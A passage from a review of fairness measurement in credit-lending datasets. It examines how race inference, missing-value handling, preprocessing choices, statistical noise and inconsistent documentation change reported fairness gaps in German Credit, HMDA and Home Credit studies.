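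If 30% of people with a surname are Black and 70% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to four in every 100,000 Black people but one in every 100,000 white people, the odds that a resident with that surname is Black are 0.3/0.7 × 4 = 1.71, a probability of 63%. An analyst who assigns each person the more likely race will classify all residents with that surname as Black and misclassify 37% of them. The formula also assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live.

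Such errors can hide a gap. If a lender denies 20% of 1,000 white applicants and 40% of 1,000 Black applicants, the true ratio of approval rates is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If the method assigns a random 20% of each group to the other group, the measured denial rates become 24% and 36%, and the ratio rises to 0.84.

Errors that aren't random can exaggerate the gap instead. The method is more likely to misclassify Black applicants as white if they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 Black applicants live in such neighbourhoods, and the lender denies 20% of them and 45% of the other 800. If the method classifies all 200 as white but makes no other errors, the group it labels as Black has a denial rate of 45%, not 40%, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

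Lenders have applicants' names, but the public HMDA file doesn't include them. Researchers who use that file can guess an applicant's missing race only from the neighbourhood and other recorded facts, which makes mistakes more likely. If they infer race from the neighbourhood, they also can't treat the result as independent evidence about how lenders treat neighbourhoods.

### Empty columns in Home Credit

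In Home Credit's main training file, the age of the borrower's car is missing for about 66% of borrowers, nearly all of whom have no car. Several columns describing the borrower's building, such as the size of its common areas, are blank for a similar share. The first of the three external credit scores is missing for 56%.

Some of these blanks predict repayment. About 8.5% of borrowers without a car had payment difficulties, compared with 7.2% of those with one. A researcher who fills the blanks in the car-age column with the median records a car for 200,000 people who don't own one. A blank external score, by contrast, may mean that a score exists but Home Credit didn't have it, or that the outside source had too little information about the borrower to produce one. A yes/no column can record the gap without inventing a value, as it can for the sentinel value used for people without a job.

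Complete-case deletion left Majumdar and colleagues with less than a third of the borrowers. Missing values in the first external score alone would account for most of that loss. People with little credit history are probably overrepresented among those removed.

### Experiments on deletion and imputation

Researchers usually measure how these choices affect a model by deleting values from a complete dataset, so that they control why each value is missing. Bhatti and colleagues did this with German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. They treated German Credit as complete, which ignores its "unknown" codes, and removed 3,620 incomplete rows from Adult. They then deleted values at a rate of 50%, in at most two columns at a time, choosing columns strongly related to the outcome. In the "missing at random" version, they made deletion more likely for people in the disadvantaged group.

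They compared deletion with imputation by the most common value, regression and nearest neighbours. For each version they trained four types of model, without the protected attribute as an input, and repeated the process 20 to 100 times depending on the dataset. They measured the gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates on a complete test set for two protected attributes in each dataset, giving 18 combinations of dataset, attribute and measure.

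The method for handling missing values had a statistically significant effect on fairness in 13 of the 18 cases, when about one would be expected by chance. In those 13, deletion most often gave the smallest gaps on average, and imputation with the most common value or nearest neighbours most often gave the largest. The type of model had a significant effect in 16 of the 18 cases. Random forests tended to be the fairest and logistic regression the least fair.

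In German Credit, the handling of blanks affected all three measures for age and two of the three for sex, though the file doesn't reliably record sex. Fairer combinations also tended to be less accurate, which was not generally true of the other two datasets. This may be because German Credit has only 1,000 loans. A third went into the test set, so if half of the remaining rows had a blank, deleting those rows left only about 330 for training. A model that learns little from so few loans may approve nearly everyone, which would leave almost no gap between groups but make the model of little use to a lender.

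Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the reason for the blanks doesn't significantly affect fairness. Their results are less clear, because the reason's effect had a p-value below 0.05 in four of the 18 combinations, including the approval gap between age groups in German Credit (p = 0.03). In three of those four, the effect also depended on how they handled the blanks. Their paper also reviews a 2021 experiment in which Zhang and Long did find a link between the kind of missingness and the fairness of predictions, though on only one dataset.

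Other experiments support the finding about deletion more than the explanation for it. Fernando and colleagues (2021) used six datasets that already had missing values and found that imputation gave more accurate but less fair models than deletion. They also found the smallest gaps in approval rates among the incomplete rows, and took this to mean that those rows were fairer. Bhatti and colleagues object that both groups may have had low rates of favourable outcomes in those rows. Low rates keep the gap small even when the disparate impact ratio is poor.

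Caton and colleagues (2022) removed values completely at random from three datasets, at rates of 1% to 10%. The percentage removed made no significant difference, but the imputation method did, and its effect depended on the type of model. A researcher who wants to use someone else's ranking of imputation methods therefore needs to check that it holds for their own model.

Bhatti and colleagues' finding that deletion is fairer also doesn't justify dropping incomplete rows from a dataset like Chicago's. They deleted rows only from the training data and measured fairness on everyone in a complete test set. In the Chicago study, people without a recorded race were missing from the measurement too, so a small gap could mean that lenders treated the groups similarly or that the applicants they treated worst were no longer in the data.

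## Experiments on what preprocessing does to fairness scores

Most of the preprocessing effects in earlier sections were found by recounting fixed records, so anyone with the same file can reproduce them. A step's effect on a trained model is harder to predict, so researchers have to train the model with and without the step and compare the fairness scores. Those scores also depend on how the loans are split into training and test sets and on random choices within the algorithm, so they can differ even if the step has no effect.

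### Hiding age, changing the encoding and balancing the data

In 2019, Valentim and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on Adult and on the 700 German Credit loans in their training set. They trained decision trees and random forests with and without the protected attribute, with two ways of encoding categories, and with several ways of balancing the data. They tested each combination with 30 random seeds and five-fold cross-validation, which splits the rows into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

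On German Credit, hiding age narrowed the gap between younger and older borrowers more than any other step. Random forests with the age column roughly reproduced the 0.129 gap in the data or widened it, while forests without the column usually narrowed the gap. The published charts show the direction of these effects more clearly than their size. In Kamiran and Calders's earlier experiment, hiding the protected attribute narrowed the gap only slightly.

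Valentim and colleagues contradict themselves about which encoding produces fairer models, so their encoding results are unusable for German Credit. Integer encoding gives each category a number, while one-hot encoding gives each category its own yes/no column. They write in their results section that one-hot encoding tended to produce fairer models, but they write in their discussion that integer encoding did.

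On Adult, the encoding comparison changes two steps at once, because only the integer version drops rows with missing values (2,399 of 32,561). Dropping them raised the gap between men and women in the data itself from 0.196 to 0.200, which looks less fair, but also raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.358 to 0.362, which looks fairer.

Undersampling means discarding rows at random until the chosen groups are the same size. Researchers often use it to give a model equal numbers of good and bad loans. Valentim and colleagues also balanced the age groups, and the four combinations of age and label. From their counts, one can work out what each method does on average to the 700 loans before training:

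| Undersampling | Rows left | Young borrowers with good loans | Older borrowers with good loans | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 59% | 72% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| By label | 420 | 38% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| By age group | 210 | 59% | 72% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| By age group and label | 172 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |

Balancing the labels makes the data fail the four-fifths rule. It keeps all 210 bad loans but only 210 of the 490 good ones, which multiplies both groups' odds of a good loan by 210/490:

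young borrowers: 62/43 × 210/490 = 0.62, a base rate of 38%

older borrowers: 428/167 × 210/490 = 1.10, a base rate of 52%

Balancing the labels changes the gap between the two groups and the disparate impact ratio, but not the ratio between the groups' odds, which also stayed the same when the bank's sample overrepresented bad loans. Valentim and colleagues found that random forests trained on label-balanced data were among the least fair of their German Credit models.

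Balancing age and label together removes the gap from the training data, but the models still favoured older borrowers when tested on ordinary loans. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the models picked up age from related columns. In this setting, hiding age sometimes widened the gap. Balancing also left only about 138 loans for each round of training, so the models had little to learn from.

### Taking one step out of a real pipeline

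In 2021, Biswas and Rajan studied what preparation steps do in code that people actually use. They collected 37 pipelines (sequences of preparation steps followed by a classifier), 32 of them from Kaggle notebooks. The pipelines contained 69 preparation steps in total. For each step, they trained the pipeline with and without it on the same 70% of the data, then compared the two versions' predictions for the other 30%. They repeated this ten times with different splits.

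Their main measure counts the people whose prediction changes:

effect of a step = net share of the unprivileged group that gains a favourable prediction − net share of the privileged group that does

This equals the change in the gap between the groups' approval rates. Most models need numbers, so an encoder can't be left out, and the experiments instead compared each encoder with one-hot encoding. That comparison can show whether another encoder gives different results, but not whether one-hot encoding is neutral.

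One German Credit pipeline used principal component analysis (PCA) to merge the columns into two new ones, and a feature selector to keep the six columns most closely related to the label. With neither step, the model approved men 11.7 percentage points more often than women. With both, it approved women 0.5 points more often. Biswas and Rajan attributed the change to the selector, which changed approvals to refusals for 1.1% of the women and 3.6% of the men. But these refusals narrow the gap by only 2.5 points, about a fifth of the total change. The effect of a step depends on which other steps are present, so the separate effects need not add up to the total. The "women" here are the 310 borrowers with the ambiguous code A92.

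Across the pipelines, they found these patterns:

| Step | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|
| Dropping rows with missing values | Less fair in two Titanic pipelines; filling the blanks was fairer |
| Numbering the categories | Changed fairness in German Credit and Titanic, compared with one-hot encoding |
| Scaling | Little effect in most pipelines |
| Keeping only the best features | Often less fair |
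| Oversampling or undersampling | Usually the largest effects; less fair in three of four datasets |
| Building new features | Often large effects, such as when a Titanic pipeline extracted titles like "Mrs" from names |

The first result doesn't generalise to three other datasets, where Bhatti and colleagues found in 2025 that deletion most often gave the smallest gaps. The Titanic file has only 891 passengers, and 20% of its rows have a missing value, so deleting those rows changes the data a lot.

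In two German Credit pipelines, one using k-nearest neighbours and the other a random forest, standardising the columns moved fairness in opposite directions. Scaling should matter for k-nearest neighbours, which relies on distances between people, but not for a random forest, which is made of decision trees. The forest's pipeline also used PCA, which is sensitive to scale, so the change in its fairness could be a real effect if PCA came after the scaling, but was probably chance if it came before.

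In their 2020 comparison of 40 Kaggle models, Biswas and Rajan had also attributed a fairer result to scaling. Most of the Bank Marketing models predicted a deposit subscription about twice as often for younger customers as for older ones. For a model with standardised columns, the ratio was 1.15. But this model was much worse at finding the customers who subscribed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of subscribers a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, was 0.18, compared with 0.33 to 0.61 for the others.

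Of two similar Adult models, the one without the column for number of years of education treated similar people less consistently. The gap between racial groups was almost the same in both models, at 0.097 and 0.096. Dropping the column may therefore have affected individual fairness without affecting group fairness.

The same study compared two Home Credit models and attributed their different scores to a setting called "balanced" class weights. The setting gives more weight to the rarer label, so it works more like undersampling by label. Biswas and Rajan instead describe it as correcting the imbalance between men and women. The scores are also doubtful, because the study apparently counted predicted payment difficulties as the favourable outcome. For the model without the setting, the scores imply a favourable prediction for about 1.2% of men and 0.6% of women, although 92% of borrowers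 have the favourable label.

### Newer tools hold the steps fixed

Recent work has done more to standardise data preparation than to test how it affects results. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) present FairPrep, software that runs different bias-mitigation methods on identically prepared data. They warn that small differences in how researchers remove outliers or split the data can change results substantially, but they don't vary those steps to measure the effect.

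Oldfield and colleagues' German Credit results show why a fairness score calculated from the data alone can mislead. One mitigation method relabelled all 1,000 loans as good, which gave a perfect disparate impact ratio of 1 but made the labels useless. The disparate impact remover left the ratio at 0.897. It could not have changed the ratio, which is calculated only from labels and group membership, because it alters only the other features. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that this method is insufficient on its own, but any benefit would appear only in the predictions of a model trained on the altered features.

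Fewer experiments change an ordinary preprocessing step. One example is Bhatti and colleagues' work on missing values. In another, from 2026, Rathod and colleagues sorted incomes into bins in two ways and found the same three denial rules with both.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose a German Credit test set has 300 loans, 45 of them to people under 25. A model approves 27 of the 45 younger borrowers (60%) and 186 of the 255 older ones (73%), a gap of 0.13. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples of this size, is

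standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. Here that gives

√( 0.60 × 0.40/45 + 0.73 × 0.27/255 ) = √( 0.0053 + 0.0008 ) = 0.078

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.28, so the data are consistent with a large disadvantage for younger borrowers and with none at all. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 45 younger borrowers, so adding older ones would barely narrow the interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, a researcher would need about 850 test loans with the same mix of ages, which would leave about 150 for training.

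The equalized odds difference is even less reliable. About 18 of the 45 younger borrowers would have bad loans, and the group's false positive rate is calculated from only those 18. If a model wrongly approved half the borrowers with bad loans in both groups, the gap between the measured false positive rates would have a standard error of about 0.13. Because the equalized odds difference uses absolute values, chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, so a model with identical underlying rates for both groups would still have an average score above 0.10 on test sets like this one.

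*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* replaces fixed cutoffs, such as a gap of 0.1, with a test that takes group size into account. It counts the favourable and unfavourable predictions for people in the group and for everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the standard error above. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every mix of the four outcomes as equally likely, then updates this with the observed counts. The method reports a violation only if the resulting interval excludes zero.

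The example needs the Bayesian version because the model approved only 27 younger borrowers and refused only 18. The interval is about −0.01 to 0.28, so the test finds no violation. The two calculations nearly agree for a group of 45 but differ greatly for tiny groups. For a group of two people in Adult, the standard formula put the gap between −0.204 and −0.192, a range far too narrow for so few people, while the Bayesian interval ran from −0.19 to 0.49. The standard formula fails here because p(1 − p) is zero when everyone in a group has the same prediction.

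In large groups, a fixed cutoff can instead miss real gaps. In one Adult subgroup, the gap was below a cutoff of 0.1 but too large to be chance. The test can detect such gaps, but researchers still have to judge whether they are large enough to matter.

### One borrower, 101 models

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of people in the test set. Training on different loans could also have produced a different model. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how often that changes a person's outcome. They set aside a test set, then used bootstrapping to create 101 training sets, drawing at random from the remaining rows so that some rows appeared more than once and others not at all. They trained one model on each training set and compared all 101 predictions for every person in the test set. In most experiments, they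 repeated this with ten different test sets.

Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of these models agree about a person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

where B is the number of models, B₀ is the number that refuse the person, and B₁ is the number that approve. If all 101 models agree, the score is 1. If 51 approve and 50 refuse, it is 0.495, and the person's outcome depends on which model the lender happens to use. Cooper and colleagues also built combined models that give the majority's answer, but only for people with a self-consistency of at least 0.75. That requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree.

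For German Credit, they used the corrected data and dropped the 310 borrowers whose sex is ambiguous, leaving 92 women and 598 men. The average results for single models were:

| Model | Women approved | Men approved | Wrong predictions, women | Wrong predictions, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.8% | 80.0% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| Decision tree | 71.2% | 70.9% | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| Random forest | 81.7% | 77.8% | 25.8% | 28.1% |

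With the same borrowers and the same preprocessing, the gap in approval rates between men and women ranges from 0.3 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the classifier. Every gap favours women, whereas studies that use the Statlog split usually find an advantage for men.

Many individual decisions were unstable. With decision trees, 65% of both women and men fell below the 0.75 threshold, compared with about 21% with logistic regression. Among the people who met the threshold with decision trees, the combined model approved 99.6% of women and 97.7% of men. The gap was small partly because the model approved almost everyone for whom it made a decision.

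Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets are close to fair when researchers average over many models, even without a mitigation method. They measure fairness mainly by how similar error rates are across groups. They argue that much of the unfairness reported in earlier papers comes from testing only a few models, when each group's error rate varies widely from model to model.

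For German Credit, that conclusion is too strong. The published false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, so they seem to be shares of the whole group rather than of the borrowers with each label. For logistic regression, the published false positive rates are 16.2% for women and 15.5% for men. Dividing them by each group's share of bad loans gives about 60% and 56%, so the gap grows from 0.7 to about 4 percentage points. For random forests, the same correction widens the gap from 2.5 to about 8 points.

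Even these larger gaps could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 92 women had bad loans, so a test set with 20% to 30% of the data would include five to eight women with bad loans. A different prediction for one of them would change the false positive rate by 13 to 20 points. Averaging over 101 models evens out the randomness of training, but the uncertainty from having so few women in the data remains. German Credit is therefore too small for this experiment to establish whether there is a gap between women and men.

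### A larger test with HMDA

Cooper and colleagues suspected that small datasets were part of the problem, so they also used HMDA. Researchers had seldom used it, probably because the records came in files of tens of gigabytes, which most personal computers can't handle easily. The team cleaned the data for 2007 to 2017, more than 140 million records, and released it with software that lets users select a state and a year. They left out newer records because the format had changed, so the release lacks the fields added in 2018.

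Their own experiments used 244,107 applications from New York and 576,978 from Texas, all from 2017, with 18 features each. They counted originated loans and approved but unaccepted applications as approvals, and denials and incomplete files as rejections. They dropped withdrawn applications and purchased loans. Their label differs from those in the other HMDA studies above because they counted incomplete files as rejections.

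For New York, they compared Hispanic applicants with everyone else. The table gives the rate of false negatives, applicants whom lenders approved but the model rejected:

| Model | Hispanic applicants | Other applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single random forest, on average | 10.1% | 9.4% | 0.7 points |
| Combined model | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.1 points |
| Combined model built from groups of forests | 8.0% | 5.8% | 2.2 points |

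The gaps are small but don't disappear. The first gap has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over repeated splits. The combined models made fewer mistakes for both groups, but the improvement was larger for other applicants, so the gap widened. The second row also covers only the people for whom the forests largely agreed. Cooper and colleagues report that Texas was also close to fair.

Large datasets make such differences measurable. With 6,000 people in one group and 55,000 in the other, and an approval rate of 75%, the standard error of the gap in approval rates would be about 0.006, compared with 0.078 in the German Credit example. Because the labels are the lenders' own decisions, a small gap in error rates doesn't show that they were fair.

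### Which preprocessing effects are larger than chance?

The 0.078 standard error applies to a gap in one model's approval rates. An experiment that removes a step usually tests both versions on the same people, so much of the noise cancels out and only the people whose predictions change matter. If a step changes 10% of predictions in each group, in both directions equally often, the standard error of its effect on the age gap is

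√( 0.10/45 + 0.10/255 ) = 0.051

so a single test would miss most effects smaller than about 0.10.

In Biswas and Rajan's feature-selection example, a 300-loan test set would have about 93 "women" and 207 "men". The selector's 2.5-point effect would come from about one woman and seven men losing their approvals. Even if nobody gained an approval, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, so the effect of the selector alone can't be distinguished from zero on one test set.

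Another of their German Credit experiments gives a direct estimate of the noise, although they didn't design it for that purpose. After undersampling the data, they added different scaling methods and measured each one's effect on the gap in approval rates. Positive numbers mean a change in women's favour:

| Scaling method | Effect with XGBoost | Effect with k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.001 | 0.035 |
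| Min-max | −0.006 | 0.095 |
| Max-abs | −0.036 | 0.079 |
| Robust | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Quantile | 0.011 | 0.077 |
| Power | −0.029 | 0.035 |

All six methods keep the values in each column in the same order. XGBoost normally builds decision trees, which use only that order, so its predictions should hardly change. But the effects range from −0.036 to 0.051, with a standard deviation of 0.031. In the 2020 study, Biswas and Rajan found that a model's statistical parity difference varied by almost the same amount over ten random splits, with an average standard deviation of 0.03. For the disparate impact ratio, the average was 0.12, so a model with a typical ratio of 0.85 could easily pass the four-fifths rule in one run and fail it in the next.

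With k-nearest neighbours, all six effects are positive and average 0.06. The overall effect may be real, because scaling changes the distances this method relies on, but all six effects are measured against the same model, and a chance error in that model would shift them together. The differences between the scaling methods are no larger than the noise. Biswas and Rajan recommend choosing a later step that offsets the bias of an earlier one, and they pick min-max scaling here. A researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best score will often be choosing one that scored best by chance.

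The other reported effects vary in strength:

| Reported effect | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|
| Hiding age narrows the gap in German Credit | Probably, because it happened in most settings over 30 seeds, though all used the same 700 loans |
| Balancing labels worsens the ratio in German Credit | Yes for the training data, where it follows from the counts; less certain for the models |
| PCA and feature selection together shift the German Credit gap by 12.2 points | Probably, at about four times the typical variation between runs |
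| Scaling makes a Bank Marketing model fairer | Probably, but the other models used different algorithms, which may explain some of the difference |
| Dropping years of education changes the racial gap in Adult | No, the difference was 0.001 |
| The treatment of missing values changes fairness | Yes in most of Bhatti and colleagues' comparisons, though the best method varied |

Researchers can measure the noise in their experiments by making a change that shouldn't affect the results, such as shuffling the column order or retraining the same pipeline with a new random seed. If that changes the fairness gap by 0.03, a change of 0.02 after a preprocessing step isn't evidence that the step had an effect.

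## When two studies of the same dataset can be compared

Suppose one paper reports that its mitigation method reduced the approval gap between younger and older borrowers in German Credit to 0.05, and another reports 0.02 for a different method. The two numbers can be compared only if both papers used the same rows, label, groups, features and fairness measure. To conclude that the second method is fairer, a reader also needs to know that the difference of 0.03 is larger than chance would produce. The two models must also be about equally accurate, because a model that approves everyone has no gap.

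### Checking the conditions

Comparing row counts is the quickest way to check whether two studies used the same version of a dataset. Tayebi and colleagues describe the Adult dataset as having 48,842 rows, *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* reports 32,561, and *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (Hertweck and Räz, 2021) reports 30,162. Adult comes as a training file and a test file. The training file alone has 32,561 rows, and removing the 2,399 incomplete ones leaves 30,162. Row counts are less useful for German Credit, because the Statlog version and South German Credit both have 1,000 rows. Most researchers who use HMDA extract their own subset, so two studies rarely share the same rows.

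Two studies can interpret the same label column differently. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) describes a 0 in German Credit as "credit denial" and reports higher denial rates among younger applicants. The bank granted all of these loans, so the figures are rates of repayment problems. They can be compared with other German Credit results, but not with denial rates from HMDA, where the label is a lender's decision.

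Studies that use the same software don't necessarily compare the same groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* loads German Credit from AIF360 for reproducibility, but compares borrowers aged 25 to 60 with everyone else. AIF360's current default divides borrowers at 25. In the recorded loans, before anyone trains a model, the gap between the two groups is 8.2 percentage points with the paper's grouping and 14.9 with the default.

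The features can differ too. *An Accounting Identity* removes the group variable before training. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* lists 20 features for German Credit, the full set, so its models apparently used the protected attribute as an input.

Even papers with the same lead author define the equalized odds difference differently. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) uses the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The formula in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) covers only true positive rates. Oldfield and colleagues average the two gaps. For the 100 invented borrowers, the score ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 depending only on the definition.

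That leaves chance. For a test set of 300 German loans, the standard error of the age gap was about 0.078. If two papers each use one random test set, the standard error of the difference between their results is about

√(0.078² + 0.078²) = 0.11

so a difference of 0.03 says almost nothing about which method is better. The real figure is slightly lower, because two random test sets from the same 1,000 loans share some borrowers. Averaging over many splits also lowers it. Testing both methods on the same split helps more, but that requires one researcher to run both.

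### How much the papers disclose

Readers can check these conditions only if papers describe how they used the data. Simson, Fabris and Kern examined 142 fairness papers on classification with tabular data, published between 2014 and June 2021. The papers used 36 datasets, and the researchers counted each paper's use of a dataset as one experiment, for a total of 280. For each experiment, they searched the paper, its appendices and any code for these details.

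Of the 262 experiments that predicted a label, 41 (16%) left the label unclear and 23 (9%) left the protected attribute unclear. The features were unclear much more often, in about half of the 262. In 98 experiments there was too little information to identify them, and in another 34 someone familiar with the dataset would have had to guess. Code for the analysis was available for only 108 of the 280 experiments (39%), even after a web search for code that the papers didn't mention.

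A paper can document its preprocessing clearly and still make a mistake. Of 22 papers on German Credit, ten reported extracting sex or gender from the data, although neither can be recovered from the file. Readers can discount those results only because the papers say how they formed their groups.

Studies of COMPAS vary in how they treat race, which has six categories in the dataset. Simson, Fabris and Kern found eight treatments in the 59 papers that explained how they used the column. Thirty-eight papers dropped some groups and 20 merged groups, and 53 of the 59 ended up with only two groups. One paper left the data unchanged, and it was the only one with Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

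None of the 36 datasets records religion. Three record a disability or health condition, but no experiment used it as a protected attribute. Papers could therefore agree completely on which method is fairest without anyone having tested it for groups defined by religion, disability or health.

The researchers later looked at fairness papers from two 2023 conferences and found that these papers used similar datasets and protected attributes. The researchers didn't count the missing information again, so documentation may have improved since 2021.

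### One dataset prepared seven ways

Simson, Fabris and Kern used Bank Marketing, a dataset of Portuguese telemarketing records, to find out whether undocumented choices matter. The nine papers in their collection that used the dataset differed in which of two files they used, whether the protected attribute was age, job or marital status, and how they divided people by age. In total, the papers used seven different combinations of these choices.

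The researchers prepared the data in all seven ways. For each version they trained the same 13 models, using ten random splits, and ranked the models by F1 score and by equalized odds difference. They then compared the rankings from each pair of versions with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

| Ranking by | Average correlation between versions |
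|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.75 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.04 |

Someone choosing a model for its predictive performance would make a similar choice whichever version of the dataset they used, but someone choosing the fairest model would not. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. The researchers repeated the test with methods designed to reduce unfairness, using accuracy and the disparate impact ratio, and the fairness rankings again changed between versions.

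The 0.04 may have several causes. Some versions compare age groups and others compare occupations, and the model that treats age groups most equally need not be the best for occupations. Chance probably contributes too, because the models' equalized odds differences were typically within 0.10 of each other, so small errors could reorder them. Rankings by statistical parity were more stable. Simson, Fabris and Kern attribute this to sample size, since their equalized odds formula uses only people with the favourable label, while statistical parity uses everyone in the test set.

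Bank Marketing isn't a lending dataset, so the figure of 0.04 doesn't apply directly to German Credit, HMDA or Home Credit. But studies of German Credit also vary the file, the protected attribute and the age rule. German Credit has about a fortieth as many rows as the Bank Marketing files, so chance should affect its rankings more. HMDA is large enough to reduce that problem, but it leaves researchers more choices about the label and the racial groups. Samad and colleagues' ranking of models changed when they measured a different pair of groups. For Home Credit, researchers also have to decide which files to join. Nobody seems to have run the seven-version test on any of the three datasets.

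### Shared loaders spread agreement and errors

Studies that load a dataset with the same software and keep its defaults will have matching data. AIF360 supplies 8 datasets, *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (Hirzel and Feffer, 2023) supplies 20, and FairGround, from Simson and colleagues, supplies 44. Hirzel and Feffer change the data as little as they can because "preprocessing impacts fairness and can be difficult to invert". FairGround preprocesses the data more, but it lets users see and change each default.

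Papers that use a shared default can also repeat the same mistake. Hirzel and Feffer leave German Credit's combined code for sex and marital status intact, but their notes list the three codes labelled male in Statlog as the privileged group. A user who follows the notes will compare the 310 borrowers whose recorded sex is ambiguous with the other 690, as AIF360 does.

The mistake can travel through several layers of software. Oldfield and colleagues built FairPrep on top of AIF360. Their description of German Credit says that gender or age is often the protected attribute, and their results don't specify which one they used. The numbers do. They report a disparate impact ratio of 0.897 and a statistical parity difference of −0.075 for the original data, and the usual sex split gives

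ratio = (201/310) / (499/690) = 0.897

difference = 201/310 − 499/690 = −0.075

Dividing borrowers at age 25 would give a ratio of about 0.8. Hertweck and Räz took their German Credit file from a 2019 comparison of fairness methods, which had already reduced sex to two values. Papers that use the same preprocessed file can report results that agree to three decimal places and still all misidentify which borrowers are women.

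Shared defaults also don't make a result comparable with studies outside the toolkit. FairGround's HMDA file has exactly two million rows, so it is probably a sample, and its column names come from the format used before 2018. When a method needs two groups, FairGround by default compares the largest group with everyone else. For race in HMDA, those groups are usually white applicants and all others. The Chicago data passed the four-fifths rule in this comparison but failed it in a comparison of white and Black applicants.

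### What a paper needs to state

Simson, Fabris and Kern recommend that papers state the dataset version, label, features, protected attributes and every processing step. They also recommend publishing the preprocessing code, even when the processed data is provided, because it is hard to trace a prepared file's origin afterwards. Researchers who use a toolkit should also give its version number, since AIF360 has changed how it classifies 25-year-olds.

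For the three lending datasets, the details most likely to affect a comparison are:

| Dataset | What to state |
|---|---|
| German Credit | Statlog or South German Credit; the age rule, including where 25-year-olds go |
| HMDA | Year, area and types of loan; which action-taken codes count as approval or denial; how race, ethnicity and joint applications became groups |
| Home Credit | Which files; how several rows became one; what happened to blanks and to the code 365243; which sex is privileged |

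Four more numbers are worth reporting in any paper, namely how many people in each group have the favourable label and how many don't. Readers can use these to calculate the base rates and the disparate impact ratio in the data, and often to identify an undocumented choice, as in the FairPrep example. If two papers on German Credit both report 110 good and 80 bad loans among young borrowers, they almost certainly used the same age rule. The number of rows left after each cleaning step is just as easy to report, and it shows which steps removed people from the data.

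### Reporting many preparations at once

Full documentation shows readers which choices a researcher made, but not what results other choices would have produced. A researcher can find this out with a multiverse analysis, which repeats the whole experiment with every combination of reasonable choices. Each combination is called a universe, and the researcher reports the results from all of them. Psychologists developed the method after many published findings in their field failed to replicate.

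Suppose a researcher compares methods A and B on the simplified Kaggle version of German Credit. There are three decisions with two options each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 universes. The gaps are invented:

| Young group | Blank account fields | Age as a feature | Gap, method A | Gap, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | Own category | Yes | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Under 25 | Own category | No | 0.05 | 0.07 |
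| Under 25 | Rows dropped | Yes | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Under 25 | Rows dropped | No | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 25 and under | Own category | Yes | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 25 and under | Own category | No | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 25 and under | Rows dropped | Yes | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 25 and under | Rows dropped | No | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A is better by 0.03 in the top row and B is better by 0.03 in the bottom row, so two papers that each reported only one of these rows would reach opposite conclusions. In the full table, which method wins depends only on the treatment of blanks, not on the age rule or the age feature.

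A wins in the four universes that keep the rows with blanks and loses in the four that drop them. In this file, dropping those rows removes many of the bank's safest borrowers. The quality of a multiverse analysis depends on the choices it includes, so a researcher who knows about this problem can reject the four universes with dropped rows, which leaves only the ones where A wins.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern applied the method to US census data, with models that predicted whether low-income people had public health insurance. They varied nine decisions, including which features to use, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to train and where to set the cutoff. This produced 61,440 universes. The equalized odds difference between racial groups ranged from 0 to 1, the whole possible range, and had little relation to how well the models predicted (a correlation of 0.15 with the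 F1 score). The most influential decision was whether the random split kept the same mix of labels or races in the training and test sets, which papers rarely discuss. This decision explained 37.5% of the variation by itself, and its interaction with the cutoff explained another 31%.

They then changed only how the models were evaluated. They kept racial groups separate or merged them into white people and everyone else, included or excluded small groups, and tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles. That gave 28 ways to score each model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. A dishonest developer could therefore make an unfair model look fair without changing its predictions, which the paper calls "fairness hacking".

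Very small groups probably account for much of that range. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data. When the groups stay separate, the score is the largest gap between any two of them, so one or two people can push it close to 1. Merging the groups removes that gap. Fairness hacking is a real danger, but a spread of 0.9 doesn't mean that the models' treatment of large groups was equally uncertain.

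Running tens of thousands of models takes a lot of computation, but it may not be necessary. When Simson, Pfisterer and Kern analysed a random 1% of the universes, their estimates of how much each decision mattered correlated at 0.996 with those from the full set. The small sample was less reliable for ranking the minor decisions.

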